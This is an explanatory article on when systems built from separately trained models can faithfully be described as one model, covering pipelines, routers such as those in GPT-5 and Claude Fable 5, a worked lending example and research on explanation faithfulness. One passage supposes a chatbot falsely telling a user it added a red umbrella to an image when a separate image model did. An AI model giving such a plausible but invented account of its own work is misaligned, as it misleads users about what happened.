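# Faithfulness of simplified explanations for systems built from separately trained models

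## Systems made of several models, and what it means to explain them

Many products that people think of as one AI system contain several machine-learning models that pass results to one another. A voice assistant may use one model to transcribe speech, another to analyse the sentence and others to rank the possible responses. One current name for such products is "compound AI systems". *Power and Limitations of Aggregation in Compound AI Systems* (2026) applies the term to anything that uses multiple AI components rather than a single model. Each separately trained model in such a system is a component.

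People who explain these systems to customers, regulators or each other often describe the whole system as if it were a single model. A one-model explanation is shorter and easier to understand than an account of the parts, but it can misstate how the system produced a result. Some terms are needed to distinguish harmless one-model explanations from misleading ones.

### Separate training

Training a model means adjusting its internal numbers until its outputs come close to the target answers in a set of examples. When engineers train a single neural network end to end, they base every adjustment on the error in its final output. The training algorithm works backwards from that error through the network's layers, a procedure called backpropagation. The early layers have no targets of their own, so the algorithm changes them in whatever way improves the final result.

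Separately trained components lack this shared signal. *Fixes That Fail* (Wu, Guo and colleagues, 2021) treats a machine-learning system as a graph in which each point is a model and each arrow carries one model's output into another model's input. It defines models as separately trained when the learning signal from a downstream model does not pass back to the models upstream of it. If v is the upstream model, w the downstream model and x the input, the system's output is w(x, v(x)). Joint training chooses v and w together to minimise the error of that output. Separate training first chooses v to minimise its error on its own task, then chooses w with v fixed. Training v this way does not penalise mistakes that harm only w's output. As a result, the paper shows, a more accurate v can make the whole system less accurate, even after engineers retrain w to suit it.

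Joint training often isn't feasible. Wu and colleagues give mostly practical reasons: a cloud provider may own one of the models, the training data may sit in different data centres, and a team may want to update a personalisation model every few hours but cannot retrain a large language model that often. Some models, such as decision trees, also provide no useful gradients for backpropagation, because their outputs change in jumps.

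Usually each component has its own data and its own objective, but components can share data and still be trained separately. Nushi, Kamar and colleagues (2016), in *On Human Intellect and Machine Failures*, study an image-captioning system whose three components each learned individually from the same collection of captioned photographs. The components count as separately trained because none of them received a training signal from the final caption. By contrast, *Power and Limitations of Aggregation in Compound AI Systems* concerns many copies of one model, each with different instructions, whose answers a designer combines. The copies share all their training, so they are several components in the ordinary sense but were not separately trained.

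### Pipelines, ensembles and routers

In a pipeline, the outputs of some components are inputs to others. The captioning system is a pipeline with three components. Its Visual Detector turns a photograph into a list of words from a 1,000-word vocabulary, each with a score. A language model then uses those words to write 500 candidate captions, without access to the photograph. A Caption Reranker selects one of the candidates, partly by comparing them with the photograph.

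In an ensemble, several components perform the same task and the system combines their outputs. Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues (2013), in *Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right?*, built a music recommender around 100 decision trees, each a branching series of tests on features such as a song's tempo or energy. Each tree learned from its own random sample of songs that the listener would probably like or dislike. If 93 of the 100 trees predict that the listener will like a song, the system recommends it with high certainty. An ensemble can also be one step in a pipeline. In this recommender, an earlier stage found people with similar listening habits and supplied the artists whose songs the trees then evaluated.

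A router decides which other component handles an input. Anthropic, which develops the Claude language models, uses one with its model Claude Fable 5. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes a classifier, a smaller AI system that detects requests in sensitive areas of biology. When the classifier flags a request, Opus 5, a model with less biological capability, answers instead. In August 2026 Anthropic rewrote the classifier's rules and retrained it. Anthropic reported about 85 percent fewer biology-related switches in its own tests, so retraining the router was enough to change which model answered most of the questions previously diverted to Opus 5.

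Some routers only partly fit the definition. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) described GPT-5 as "a unified system", although it consisted of a fast model, a slower reasoning model and a router that chose between them. OpenAI kept training the router on signals from the finished product, including how often users switched models and which responses they preferred, so one component did receive information about final results. OpenAI has since cut back this kind of routing. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs* reports that OpenAI removed it for users on the free and Go plans in an update dated December 11. According to a later OpenAI help page, the Instant setting on the Plus and Pro plans does not move complex requests to a higher thinking level either, though ChatGPT can still switch automatically for safety.

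A single product name can hide a router even from professional testers. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, describes how independent testers scored Claude Fable 5 when some of its requests went to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Artificial Analysis counted the older model's answers, so its Fable 5 scores combined the work of two models. Vals AI published two sets of scores, one that included the fallback answers and one that counted every refusal as a failure. Either choice is defensible, but a reader who sees only a blended score and thinks it measures one model has unknowingly accepted a one-model explanation.

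### The loan example

In a simple lending pipeline, a credit bureau's model scores applicants, and a bank's model uses that score to decide on loans. Each company trained its model on its own records, and the bureau did not use errors in the bank's decisions to train its model.

Three facts about the applicant matter, and each takes the value 1 if true and 0 if false:

- h: the applicant has a long credit history
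- p: the applicant has no missed payments
- i: the applicant's income is sufficient

The bureau's model outputs 1 if h and p are both 1, and otherwise outputs 0. The bank's model receives the bureau's output and i, but never h or p. It approves the loan if both of its inputs are 1, and otherwise refuses it.

| h (long history) | p (no missed payments) | i (sufficient income) | Bureau's output | Bank's decision |
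|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Refuse |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | Refuse |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | Refuse |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | Refuse |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Refuse |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | Refuse |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | Refuse |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | Approve |

Of the three applicants with sufficient income and a bureau output of 0, one has a short history, one has a missed payment and one has both. The bank's model receives the same pair of numbers for all three. If the bank explains its own model to them, it can truthfully cite only the bureau's output.

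Real lending has the same difficulty. Chen, Lundberg and Lee (2022), in *Explaining a series of models by propagating Shapley values*, used real credit data to simulate a larger version, in which a fraud score and a credit score feed into a bank's model. An explanation of the bank's model alone ranks the two scores as very important, but consumers can't see how those scores are calculated, and the features that matter may be inputs to the scores. The companies that own the scores treat their models as proprietary, so no single institution can normally inspect the whole pipeline.

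### Kinds of explanation

A local explanation concerns one output for one input. For the applicant with a long history, a missed payment and sufficient income, "the system refused this applicant because of the missed payment" is a local explanation. The table supports it, since the same applicant with no missed payments gets the loan. A global explanation concerns the system's behaviour over all its inputs, or over a stated range of them, for example "the system refuses everyone with a missed payment". *Explainability Fact Sheets* (Sokol and Flach, 2020) puts explanations of a subgroup at a separate level, called cohort. Under the definitions here, an explanation of how the system treats applicants with long histories is global, with a stated range.

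A surrogate is a simpler model trained to reproduce another system's outputs. Kulesza and colleagues made one by training a single decision tree on the predictions of their hundred trees. The usual measure of a surrogate is its output fidelity, the share of inputs from a stated distribution on which it and the system give the same output. This share can change greatly with the distribution. For example, a surrogate that refuses every loan applicant has an output fidelity of seven in eight if all eight kinds of applicant are equally common, but it is wrong most of the time if most real applicants meet all three conditions.

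An attribution divides an output among inputs or components or, more often, divides the difference between that output and the output for a reference input, called the baseline. Suppose we want to explain the result for the approved applicant (h = 1, p = 1, i = 1), and the baseline is an applicant who differs only in having a short history. The baseline applicant is refused, so the whole difference is attributed to h. If the baseline applicant instead meets none of the conditions, all three facts differ and no single one would have been enough for approval, so the attribution needs a rule for sharing the credit, such as the Shapley value from game theory.

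The choice of baseline thus changes the question that an attribution answers. Chen and colleagues explained one model's mortality prediction for a 74-year-old man using two baselines. Age and gender dominated when he was compared with the general population. When he was compared with other older men, gender no longer contributed, age contributed less, and physical activity contributed much more.

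An intervention sets an input or a component's output to a chosen value and then runs the rest of the system. In the loan example, someone could take the applicant with the missed payment, set the bureau's output to 1 and run the bank's model. The bank's model would approve the loan, which shows that the refusal came through the bureau's output and not through income.

Nushi and colleagues did this with the captioning system. They paid online workers to correct one component's output, then fed the correction back into the running system. In one case, the detector had wrongly listed a computer in a picture of a teddy bear wearing glasses. Correcting the word list made the caption worse, because the language model assigned a low probability to a teddy bear wearing glasses and generated a caption about a person instead. This would have been hard to predict from the detector's accuracy alone.

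### Faithful and plausible explanations

An explanation can be convincing without accurately describing the system. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish two qualities that earlier research had often conflated: plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the process by which the model reached its output. For a system of several models, that process includes what each component does and what the components pass to each other.

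Jacovi and Goldberg's clearest example is an imaginary tool that highlights the words a model supposedly relied on. It highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when the model is wrong. Users soon get better at judging when to trust the model, because the explanations look sensible exactly when the answers are correct, even though every highlight is false by design. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that neither users' performance nor their opinion of an explanation can measure its faithfulness. In practice, a judge who reads a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, with a persuasive but unfaithful explanation, may be worse off than a judge who gets no explanation.

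They also argue against treating faithfulness as all or nothing. An explanation approximates the process it describes and so loses information, which means a determined critic can nearly always find an input where the two differ. It is more useful to ask how faithful an explanation is for a particular task and range of inputs. *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI* (2026) makes a related mathematical argument that an AI system and its explanation cannot satisfy four conditions at once. Two of the conditions are that humans can interpret the explanation and that it is completely faithful. The argument does not rule out an explanation that meets both, as long as one of the other two conditions fails.

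### Soundness and completeness

Kulesza and colleagues divide the truthfulness of an explanation into soundness and completeness, terms they borrowed from formal logic. Soundness is the extent to which each part of an explanation is true of the underlying system ("nothing but the truth"). Completeness is how much of the system the explanation covers ("the whole truth").

An explanation can be sound but incomplete, or complete but unsound, and Kulesza and colleagues wrote both kinds to study what listeners learn from them. The sound but incomplete version showed real trees from the ensemble, but left out the overview of how the recommender worked and showed only five of the 15 similar listeners. The complete but unsound version included the overview and all 15 listeners, but replaced the hundred trees with a rule about a single feature of the song.

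The loan system shows the same contrast. "The bank's model refuses applicants with insufficient income" is sound but very incomplete, since it leaves out the bureau. Suppose someone describes both models, every input and the link between the models, but writes that the bureau's model outputs 1 for a long history *or* no missed payments, when it requires both. That description covers the whole system but is unsound, and it gives the wrong decision for two of the eight applicants, those with sufficient income who meet only one of the bureau's two conditions.

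An explanation that covers every component is still incomplete if it omits how they combine. *Explanation Beyond Intuition* (2025) gives the example of a medical model in which one part computes a risk from age and another computes a risk from blood pressure. A person could understand both parts perfectly and not know whether the model adds the two risks or multiplies them. In the loan case, someone might learn that the bureau's model uses history and payments, and that the bank's model uses income and the bureau's output, and still not know whether a high income can make up for a bad score. It cannot, but they could learn this only from a statement of how the bank's model combines its inputs.

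Is the sentence "the system approves applicants who have a long credit history, no missed payments and sufficient income" a faithful explanation of the system? It gives the right decision in every row of the table, so its output fidelity is 100 percent whatever the mix of applicants. It mentions neither the bureau's model nor the bank's. Jacovi and Goldberg identify an assumption behind many tests of faithfulness, that two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning process. The sentence passes by that standard. But it would equally well describe a single model that checked all three conditions itself, and such a model has no bureau output for anyone to overwrite or get wrong.

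## When several models can truthfully be described as one

The sentence "the system approves applicants who have a long credit history, no missed payments and sufficient income" predicts every decision of the two-model lending system. Someone who goes on to call that system "one model" could be making any of three claims:

- **Same outputs:** a single model would give the same output for every input.
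- **Same steps:** the system reaches its outputs by the steps that a single model would take.
- **Same response to change:** the system behaves as a single model would when someone retrains or replaces part of it.

For the lending system, only the claim about outputs is true.

### Same outputs

Write the bureau's model as b(h, p) = h × p, which equals 1 only when both facts are 1. Write the bank's model as k(s, i) = s × i, where s is the bureau's output. Feeding one into the other gives

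k(b(h, p), i) = h × p × i.

This is a single rule that turns three facts into one decision, so it is a function in the mathematical sense. So is any pipeline whose components are fixed and deterministic, meaning that they don't change and each always gives the same output for the same input. The same is true of ensembles and routers. If r(x) is the component that a router picks for input x, the system outputs whatever r(x) produces from x, which is again one output per input.

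The claim about outputs is therefore easy to make but not very informative, because it is equally true of a system with two components and one with two hundred.

The conditions for describing several models as a single function are harder to meet in real systems. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same request can produce different answers, and the function has to give a probability for each one. The function must also take in everything that affects the output. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, smaller "mini" models took over once a user reached a usage limit. The same question could go to a different model later in the day, so a one-function description of GPT-5 needed the user's recent message count as an input.

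*Interpreting Agentic Systems* (Zhu, Gandhi et al., 2026) describes systems that are even harder to describe truthfully as one model. Several language-model agents divide up a task, call outside tools and store results in a memory that later steps read. The paper argues that explanation methods developed mainly for static models have clear limitations here. A function from inputs to outputs still exists, but today's answer may depend on something an agent stored last week, which a user who sees only today's request can't work out.

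### Same steps

A product of three numbers is the same however we group them. The lending system computes (h × p) × i. A different system could compute h × (p × i), with a payments company's model combining the payment record with income and the bank's model then including credit history. The two systems agree on all eight kinds of applicant, so comparing their decisions would never show which one the bank uses. The difference matters to an applicant whose record wrongly shows a missed payment, because the bureau's model uses that record in the first system and the payments company's model uses it in the second.

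Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, make a parallel argument about machine learning in science. Researchers often train a model to predict a natural phenomenon, explain the model, and treat that explanation as an account of the phenomenon. Oh and Jin argue that this inference fails even when the predictions are perfect and the explanation is perfectly faithful. Accuracy tests compare the model's outputs with outcomes in the world, and faithfulness tests compare the explanation with the model. Neither test uses information about how the phenomenon works, so the explanation can suggest a hypothesis about the phenomenon but cannot confirm it.

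The same reasoning applies when we explain a system of several models instead of a natural phenomenon. A one-model explanation that matches every output describes one way the system could work. But evidence of how it actually works is easier to get than in science, because somebody connected the components and can list the connections.

### Same response to change

Suppose the bureau retrains its model on newer records, and the new model ignores credit history and outputs 1 whenever the applicant has no missed payments. The bank doesn't change its own model. The system used to compute h × p × i and now computes p × i.

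The bureau's output changes for two of the eight kinds of applicant, both with a short history and no missed payments. The bank still refuses those with insufficient income, but it now approves those with sufficient income.

The bank can truthfully tell a regulator that it has not changed its model, and its description of that model, "approve if the bureau's output is 1 and income is sufficient", is as accurate as before. But the one-model sentence is now false, and a person who knew only that sentence would probably conclude that the bank had relaxed its lending policy.

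A single model that checked all three conditions itself would not have reacted to the bureau's retraining. Even a system with the same steps could respond differently if an engineer trained both stages together, as one network that first computes h × p and then multiplies the result by i. Retraining that network would adjust both stages to the new data. In the real pipeline, the bank's model stays fitted to the bureau's old output until the bank retrains it, and the bank may not know it has any reason to.

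By contrast, a question about changing the applicant, such as "Would this person have got the loan with a longer history?", is about the system as it stands. Anyone with a table of its outputs for the relevant inputs can answer it.

### Omission, abstraction, idealisation and error

A one-model explanation always departs from the full story of the system. Four kinds of departure are easy to confuse.

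| Departure | What the writer does | Example from the original lending system |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | Leaves something out | "The system refuses applicants with insufficient income." |
| Abstraction | Replaces details with a true but coarser description | "The system approves applicants with a good credit record and sufficient income." |
| Idealisation | Keeps a known falsehood because it helps | "One model checks your history, your payments and your income." |
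| Error | States a falsehood by mistake | "A high income can make up for a missed payment." |

Fleisher (2022), in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, notes that philosophers sometimes use "abstraction" for leaving things out and "idealisation" for misrepresenting them. He sets the distinction aside because his argument does not depend on it. It matters for explanations that describe several models as one, because such an explanation can be sound throughout if it only omits or abstracts, but not if it idealises.

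A sound explanation can still do harm through what it omits. COMPAS is a proprietary tool that American courts use to predict whether a person will be arrested again after release. Rudin (2018) writes in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that COMPAS does not factor in the seriousness of the current crime. Judges are supposed to combine the score with that seriousness, and Rudin suspects that many don't know this. A judge who assumes that the score already covers the current crime will give the crime's seriousness too little weight, or none.

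The same sentence can be an idealisation from one writer and an error from another. A bank employee makes an error if she writes that one model checks everything because she wrongly believes that the bank's model receives credit histories. A colleague who knows that it doesn't might write the same sentence as an idealisation, because applicants mainly need to know which facts count.

A well-intended distortion can still fail, however. Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, uses the map of the London Underground to illustrate idealisation. The map straightens tunnels that really bend. Passengers don't need to know the tunnels' shape, and they find their way more easily with the bends removed. Elsewhere she describes an idealisation that failed. In 2021 the Dutch health institute RIVM modelled the spread of nitrogen pollution and, to save computation, treated nitrogen from roads as travelling only five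 kilometres, while nitrogen from farms travelled much further. This distorted the comparison between roads and farms, which mattered a great deal to the people being blamed. Farms received a disproportionate share of the blame, and the modellers later removed the distortion.

### How a false description can give understanding

Fleisher's argument concerns explanation models, which are simpler models built to explain a more complex one. His main example is LIME, which explains one decision by making many slightly altered copies of the input and recording the original model's output for each. It then fits a simple weighted sum to those results, giving most importance to the copies closest to the original input. The largest weights mark the features that mattered most near that case. The original model may be a neural network that works nothing like a weighted sum.

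His defence of such methods has three premises.

1. A person understands why something happened if they grasp information about the causal patterns behind it and can use that information. Understanding comes in degrees.
2. Scientific models can provide such understanding even though they deliberately misrepresent their subject.
3. Explanation models misrepresent AI systems in a relevantly similar way.

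It follows that an explanation model can provide real understanding of an AI system even though it works differently and sometimes gives different outputs.

Fleisher takes the account of understanding mainly from the philosopher Angela Potochnik. She describes a causal pattern as a regularity, possibly with exceptions, in what happens when someone changes one thing and holds others fixed. On this account, understanding requires fairly little. An applicant who learns that a short history caused the refusal, and can work out what a longer one would have done, has some understanding of the decision without having heard of the bureau.

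The premise that false assumptions can aid scientific understanding has strong support. The philosopher Catherine Elgin points out that the ideal gas law describes molecules that take up negligible space and do not attract each other, and no such molecules exist. Students still learn something true from it about pressure, volume and temperature. Potochnik's example concerns vampire bats, which share blood from their hunts with hungry neighbours. To explain how this sharing could evolve, biologists use a game theory model in which bats that share with each other do better over time. The model assumes an infinite population that reproduces asexually. Both assumptions are far from true, but they help biologists isolate the effect of repeated sharing from everything else that affects which bats survive.

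The comparison between AI explanations and scientific models is the most debatable of the three premises. Fleisher supports it with three benefits that idealisations in science tend to have: they make a model simple enough to use, they show which factors make no difference (as the ideal gas law does by setting the attraction between molecules to zero), and they focus attention on one causal pattern among many. He finds all three in LIME. He treats them as evidence, but not proof, that a misrepresentation is an idealisation, and accepts that anyone can make a model simple by making it false.

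The statement "one model checks your history, your payments and your income" is simple, and it focuses on the pattern that applicants care about, from their own circumstances to the decision. But it is less likely to work as a flag. A flag works because competent readers notice the falsehood and realise that the writer is marking something as unimportant. Physicists can do this with the gas law because they know that real molecules attract each other. Loan applicants will take the statement literally, since they have no reason to doubt that one model checks everything. Sullivan similarly argues that the gas law succeeds partly because its users know where it departs from the truth, while many people who receive explanations of AI know little about how the systems work.

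The sentence also implies that the division between the bureau and the bank is unimportant. That division does not affect today's decisions, but it greatly affects what happens when the bureau retrains its model. The sentence is therefore a defensible idealisation for someone who wants to predict a decision, but it misleads someone who wants to know what could change the system's behaviour.

### Rudin's objection and the replies

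Rudin's paper is the best-known attack on explaining complex models after the fact. She writes that "explanations must be wrong", and gives three arguments.

She begins by arguing that if an explanation were completely faithful to what the original model computes, it would equal the original model, and nobody would need the original. Any explanation worth having alongside the original must therefore differ from it somewhere.

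This is a good argument against the explanations Rudin has in mind, which are separate models meant to replicate most of another model's behaviour. It is weaker against explanations that make a narrower claim. For example, "This refusal came through the bureau's output" is true of some applicants but does not replicate any model's behaviour. In the lending system, even a perfect copy would not replace the original, because there are two models only because two companies hold the data. The rule h × p × i gives every decision correctly, but the bank cannot apply it because only the bureau holds the applicant's history and payment record.

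Rudin next argues that imperfect copies can't be trusted. An explanation model that agrees with the original on 90 percent of cases is wrong on the other 10 percent, so nobody can trust any particular explanation. One reply, drawn from science, is that an idealisation can be reliable within known limits. Physicists know that the ideal gas law fails at high pressure and switch to another equation there. Whether users can trust an explanation therefore depends largely on whether they can tell which cases belong to the 10 percent, and with current methods they often can't. Sullivan cites a comparison in which the best method of its kind approached only 85 percent agreement, and experiments in which researchers manipulated LIME so that its explanations hid the most important feature.

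Rudin's strongest argument applies even when an explanation model's outputs match the original's. Most models that predict rearrest use age and criminal history but not race. Because race is correlated with both in the data, an explanation model could predict the original's outputs fairly well with the rule "this person is predicted to be arrested because they are black", but the stated reason would be false. Rudin thinks something like this happened when the news organisation ProPublica fitted a model that included race to COMPAS's scores and concluded that COMPAS depended on race.

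Sullivan considers three possible rules for judging whether a simplification has kept what matters. The mapping rule requires the explanation model to give the same output as the original for every input. The elimination rule requires the original model to give the same decision after we remove the features that the explanation treats as irrelevant. The probabilistic rule is looser, and requires only that a rule such as these holds with a probability above a chosen threshold. The race-based rule could come close to satisfying the mapping rule, but it would fail the elimination rule because it treats age and criminal history as irrelevant, and removing them would change many of the original model's predictions.

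Rudin seems right about much current practice, but her claim that a false explanation is bound to fail is too strong. Fleisher sees no reason in principle why explanations that depart from the original model cannot give understanding, though he concedes that successful uses may be rare at present, partly because different methods often disagree about the same decision. Sullivan goes further and finds that the leading methods commonly fail as idealisations. *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (2025) defends such methods, but cites critics' finding that some of them produced reassuring explanations even for untrained models.

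Her main remedy is to use models that people can understand directly. She reports that a model with three rules, based on age and past crimes, predicts rearrest as accurately as COMPAS. This remedy would help less when the components have separate owners. The bureau's rule and the bank's rule are each about as simple as a rule can be, but an applicant who sees only the bank's rule still can't find out why the bureau's output was 0.

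She also suggests calling many so-called explanations "summaries of predictions", a term that suits one-model explanations well. The three-condition sentence about loans is an excellent summary of predictions, and calling it that avoids any claim about how many models there are or what passes between them.

### One name for several models: GPT-5 and after

OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5* put the heading "One unified system" directly above a sentence listing GPT-5's parts, which makes the heading a true abstraction. The same post described GPT-5 as a system that "knows when to respond quickly and when to think longer", which is closer to an idealisation because a separate router made that choice. *From GPT-3 to GPT-5* (2026) claims that OpenAI's presentation deliberately makes the definition of "model" unclear. Intent is hard to establish from documents that name the components so openly, but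 the name "GPT-5" did cover routing and safety measures as well as the models that wrote the answers.

GPT-5's safety depended partly on how its router divided prompts between a fast model, gpt-5-main, and a reasoning model, gpt-5-thinking. OpenAI reported most safety results separately for the two. In one test, OpenAI used known tricks to try to get help with non-violent crimes. The reasoning model gave unsafe answers 0.5 percent of the time and the fast model 6.6 percent. If these rates held whichever prompts each model received, a system that sent half the prompts to each would fail about 3.6 percent of the time. Retraining the router could move that figure anywhere between 0.5 and 6.6 percent without changing either answering model.

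OpenAI wrote in August 2025 that it planned to merge these abilities into a single model. In the meantime the arrangement changed repeatedly, often in its routing. The Decoder's *OpenAI says ChatGPT update improves response style and quality* (2026) reported that in February 2026 the router still sent questions to the fast Instant model when it detected no need for reasoning. It also reported that users who ran out of credits for heavier models got Instant. The following month The Decoder reported that OpenAI had moved automatic switching into a settings menu, and that many users had found the routing opaque when it launched. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 in ChatGPT* later described a control for turning the switching on or off.

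At launch, adding "think hard about this" to a question could make the router choose the reasoning model. According to a later OpenAI help page, from the period of GPT-6 Sol, asking ChatGPT to "think harder" no longer triggers an automatic switch. A user who had learned in 2025 that ChatGPT was one model that thinks harder on request would have had a rule that worked at first, but no way to tell why it stopped working.

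Customers can change the routing too. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu models and limits* describes a setting that lets an administrator redirect automatic reasoning requests from GPT-5.5 Thinking to the smaller Thinking mini. Staff in that workspace then get answers from a different model, even though they have changed nothing and OpenAI has retrained nothing. This case is like the earlier example of the retrained bureau, except that an administrator makes the change instead of the bureau.

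A system's behavior can change without any change to its trained components. In January 2026 OpenAI made GPT-5.2 Instant more conversational by default, and its *Model Release Notes* list this as an update to the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before the user's message. An account that covered every model and connection but left out those instructions could not have explained the new tone.

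### Which products still combine models

OpenAI has greatly reduced ChatGPT's automatic routing by difficulty, although the company's help page still refers to automatic switching for business and enterprise workspaces.

In August 2026, Opus 5 was still answering some biology requests sent to Claude Fable 5. Anthropic's retraining of the classifier that selects these requests is a close real-world counterpart to the bureau's retraining. Fallbacks like this can mislead anyone who judges a model by its answers. For example, a biologist who gets a weak answer might conclude that Fable 5 is bad at biology, when the answer came from Opus 5.

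Voice products combine models in another way. ChatGPT Voice has its own voice models, called GPT-Live. In release notes dated 9 September 2026, OpenAI announced that it could also use GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra when it needs to search or to reason through a harder question. The same update removed a fallback, so Plus and Pro subscribers no longer move to a smaller voice model when they reach their limit.

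Version names hide some of this variety. OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT* lists three GPT-5.6 models, Sol, Terra and Luna, and the choice available depends on the product and the customer's plan. OpenAI's *Improving GPT-5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* states that moving from Instant to a higher effort should feel like the model taking extra time, not like switching to a different mode. Users may well prefer that, but it means they can't rely on the feel of a conversation to tell them how many models took part.

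Image generation raises a different problem, because the user may ask one component to explain another's work. Suppose a chatbot turns a request for "a street in Lisbon at dusk" into a longer prompt and sends it to a separately trained image model. The picture includes a red umbrella, and the user asks why. If the chatbot's prompt mentioned a red umbrella, the chatbot can answer truthfully by quoting the prompt. If it did not, the umbrella came from the image model, and the chatbot has no record of how that model produced it. "I added it for a splash of colour" would then sound natural but be false. Seeing the finished picture would not help the chatbot much, because the picture does not show why the umbrella is there.

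A faithful answer would be "my prompt didn't mention an umbrella, so the image model added it". The user could then add "no umbrella" to the prompt and run the image model again with the same random starting point. That would show whether the prompt can control the umbrella, but not why the image model added one.

Not every chatbot that makes pictures uses a separate image model, because engineers can also train one model to produce both text and images. Public feature lists may not show which design a product has. For example, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 help page lists image generation as unavailable with the Pro model, which could reflect either a separate image model or a restriction on a single model that does both.

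### Matching the detail to the purpose

Sullivan evaluates any simplification by first asking what the explanation is for. For systems of several models, her approach suggests that an explanation can leave out the division between two components if nothing the reader wants to do depends on it.

The claim about outputs is enough for predicting an output. An applicant deciding whether to apply can use the three-condition sentence without knowing about the bureau. The sentence should come with a date and the range of applicants it covers, because it is true only of the current versions of both models and may not hold for unusual cases.

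An applicant who wants to contest a decision needs a fuller explanation. Suppose the bureau has recorded a missed payment by mistake. "You were refused because of a missed payment" correctly identifies the fact to dispute, but it suggests that the bank holds the record and can correct it. The applicant needs to know that the bureau's output led to the refusal and that the bureau used the payment record. Fleisher adds a moral requirement that the stated reason must have driven the decision. Otherwise, the institution has failed to respect the applicant's right to an explanation, however helpful the statement sounded. A merely probable reason is not enough either. Sullivan accepts probable reasons for finding faults in a model, but notes that people who receive a decision may want the actual reason.

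To repair a fault, an engineer needs to see what the components passed to each other in the failed cases, and to test corrections. If the bank refuses someone who meets all three conditions, the one-model sentence shows that something has failed but not where. The bureau's output narrows the search, since a 0 points to the bureau's model or its records and a 1 points to the bank's side. Responsibility is harder to assign when one component has adapted to another's mistakes, as the captioning system with the bespectacled teddy bear suggests.

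Forecasting the effect of an update requires the most information. The forecaster has to know which component will change, how its outputs will change, what the other components do with those outputs, and whether anyone will retrain them in response. Suppose the bureau announces that it will drop credit history, and the bank has 1,000 applicants, of whom 120 have a short history, no missed payments and sufficient income. Someone who knows both rules can predict 120 extra approvals, but someone who knows only the one-model description can't tell whether the change will affect the bank.

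## What people learn from a one-model explanation

People who write one-model explanations usually assume that these are easier to understand than an account of the parts, but few experiments have tested this. *Simplicity isn't as simple as you think*, an abstract from an interpretability workshop, calls the consequences of favouring simpler explanations a knowledge gap.

The existing experiments measure four outcomes: how well people answer questions about the system (measured understanding), how well they think they understand it (felt understanding), how far they believe the explanation (trust), and how well they do a job that involves the system (task performance). An applicant who reads that one model checks her history, payments and income might predict every decision correctly, feel that she understands the system and trust the explanation, but still ask the bank to correct a record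 that only the bureau holds.

### The music-recommender study

The experiment closest to the question is the 2013 study by Kulesza and colleagues, whose music recommender combined a nearest-neighbour search with 100 decision trees. Each participant first named five artists. The system then searched the records of about 200,000 users of Last.fm, an online music service, for the 15 people whose listening overlapped most with that list. It took 20 more artists from those 15 listeners and collected each artist's 25 most popular songs. The trees classified all 500 songs, and the system recommended the eight predicted with the most confidence to suit the participant.

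The researchers recruited 17 people aged 19 to 34, none with a background in computer science, and assigned them at random to four groups. Participants listened to their songs while reading explanations on paper. After each song, a researcher asked why they thought the system had chosen it, and they completed a questionnaire at the end. Everyone received a list of the song features the system could use, a sheet about listeners with similar tastes and a sheet about each song, but the rest of the material varied by group.

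| Group | People | How the song sheet explained the hundred trees | Similar listeners shown | Certainty shown | Flowchart of the whole system |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real trees, full account | 4 | A sample of the real trees | 15 | Yes | Yes |
| One feature, full account | 4 | One tree with a single test | 15 | Yes | Yes |
| Single tree, partial account | 5 | One tree with several tests | 10 | Yes | No |
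| Real trees, short account | 4 | A sample of the real trees | 5 | No | No |

The single tree and the one-feature tree were both surrogates for the ensemble, so each gave a one-model explanation of it. The one-feature sheet might attribute a song's recommendation to its danceability alone. Kulesza and colleagues compared this sheet to commercial explanations, such as a film service that cites only a film's genre. Every group also learned that similar listeners had supplied the artists, so no group received a one-model explanation of the whole recommender.

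### What the participants learned

The researchers measured understanding by counting each person's correct statements about the system, subtracting the incorrect ones and converting the result to a scale from 0 to 10. The group with real trees and a full account had three of the top four scores. The one-feature group had the second-highest average. Most of the single-tree group scored near the bottom, which surprised the researchers, who had expected this middle option to best balance detail and simplicity. The group with real trees and a short account also did badly.

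Nobody understood the system perfectly, and the highest score was 8.4. Every participant at some point thought the recommender had information it did not have, such as the tone of the singer's voice, although everyone had the full list of features. People also found features easier to learn than processes. In the final questionnaire, only participants with real trees and a full account correctly described how the system selected songs.

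The study did not ask participants to rate their own understanding, but the researchers recorded each time someone admitted to not knowing something, sounded unsure or wanted more detail. People who saw real trees did this an average of 7.0 times each, compared with 3.3 for the others. The average of 7.0 combines the group with the best scores and a group with some of the worst, so it is not evidence that real trees left people knowing less.

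The three lowest trust scores all came from the one-feature group, even though that group came second in understanding. One member could not see why the sheet kept citing loudness and never energy. These participants correctly judged their explanations to be inaccurate. They also judged them to be incomplete, which Kulesza and colleagues treat as a mistake because this group had one of the fullest accounts. But a reader can reasonably call a sheet that mentions only loudness both false and incomplete, because it leaves out the other features that the hundred trees used.

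The one-feature group was nevertheless the most positive about whether the explanations were worth the effort of reading. Its ratings of benefit relative to effort were more than three times as favourable as those of the two groups with less complete explanations. People can apparently distrust one part of an explanation and still find the whole worth reading.

### What the study can and cannot show

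The single-tree group may have scored poorly because one tree replaced a hundred, because it saw fewer similar listeners than the top group, or because it had no flowchart. Its low scores therefore don't establish that the replacement itself harms understanding.

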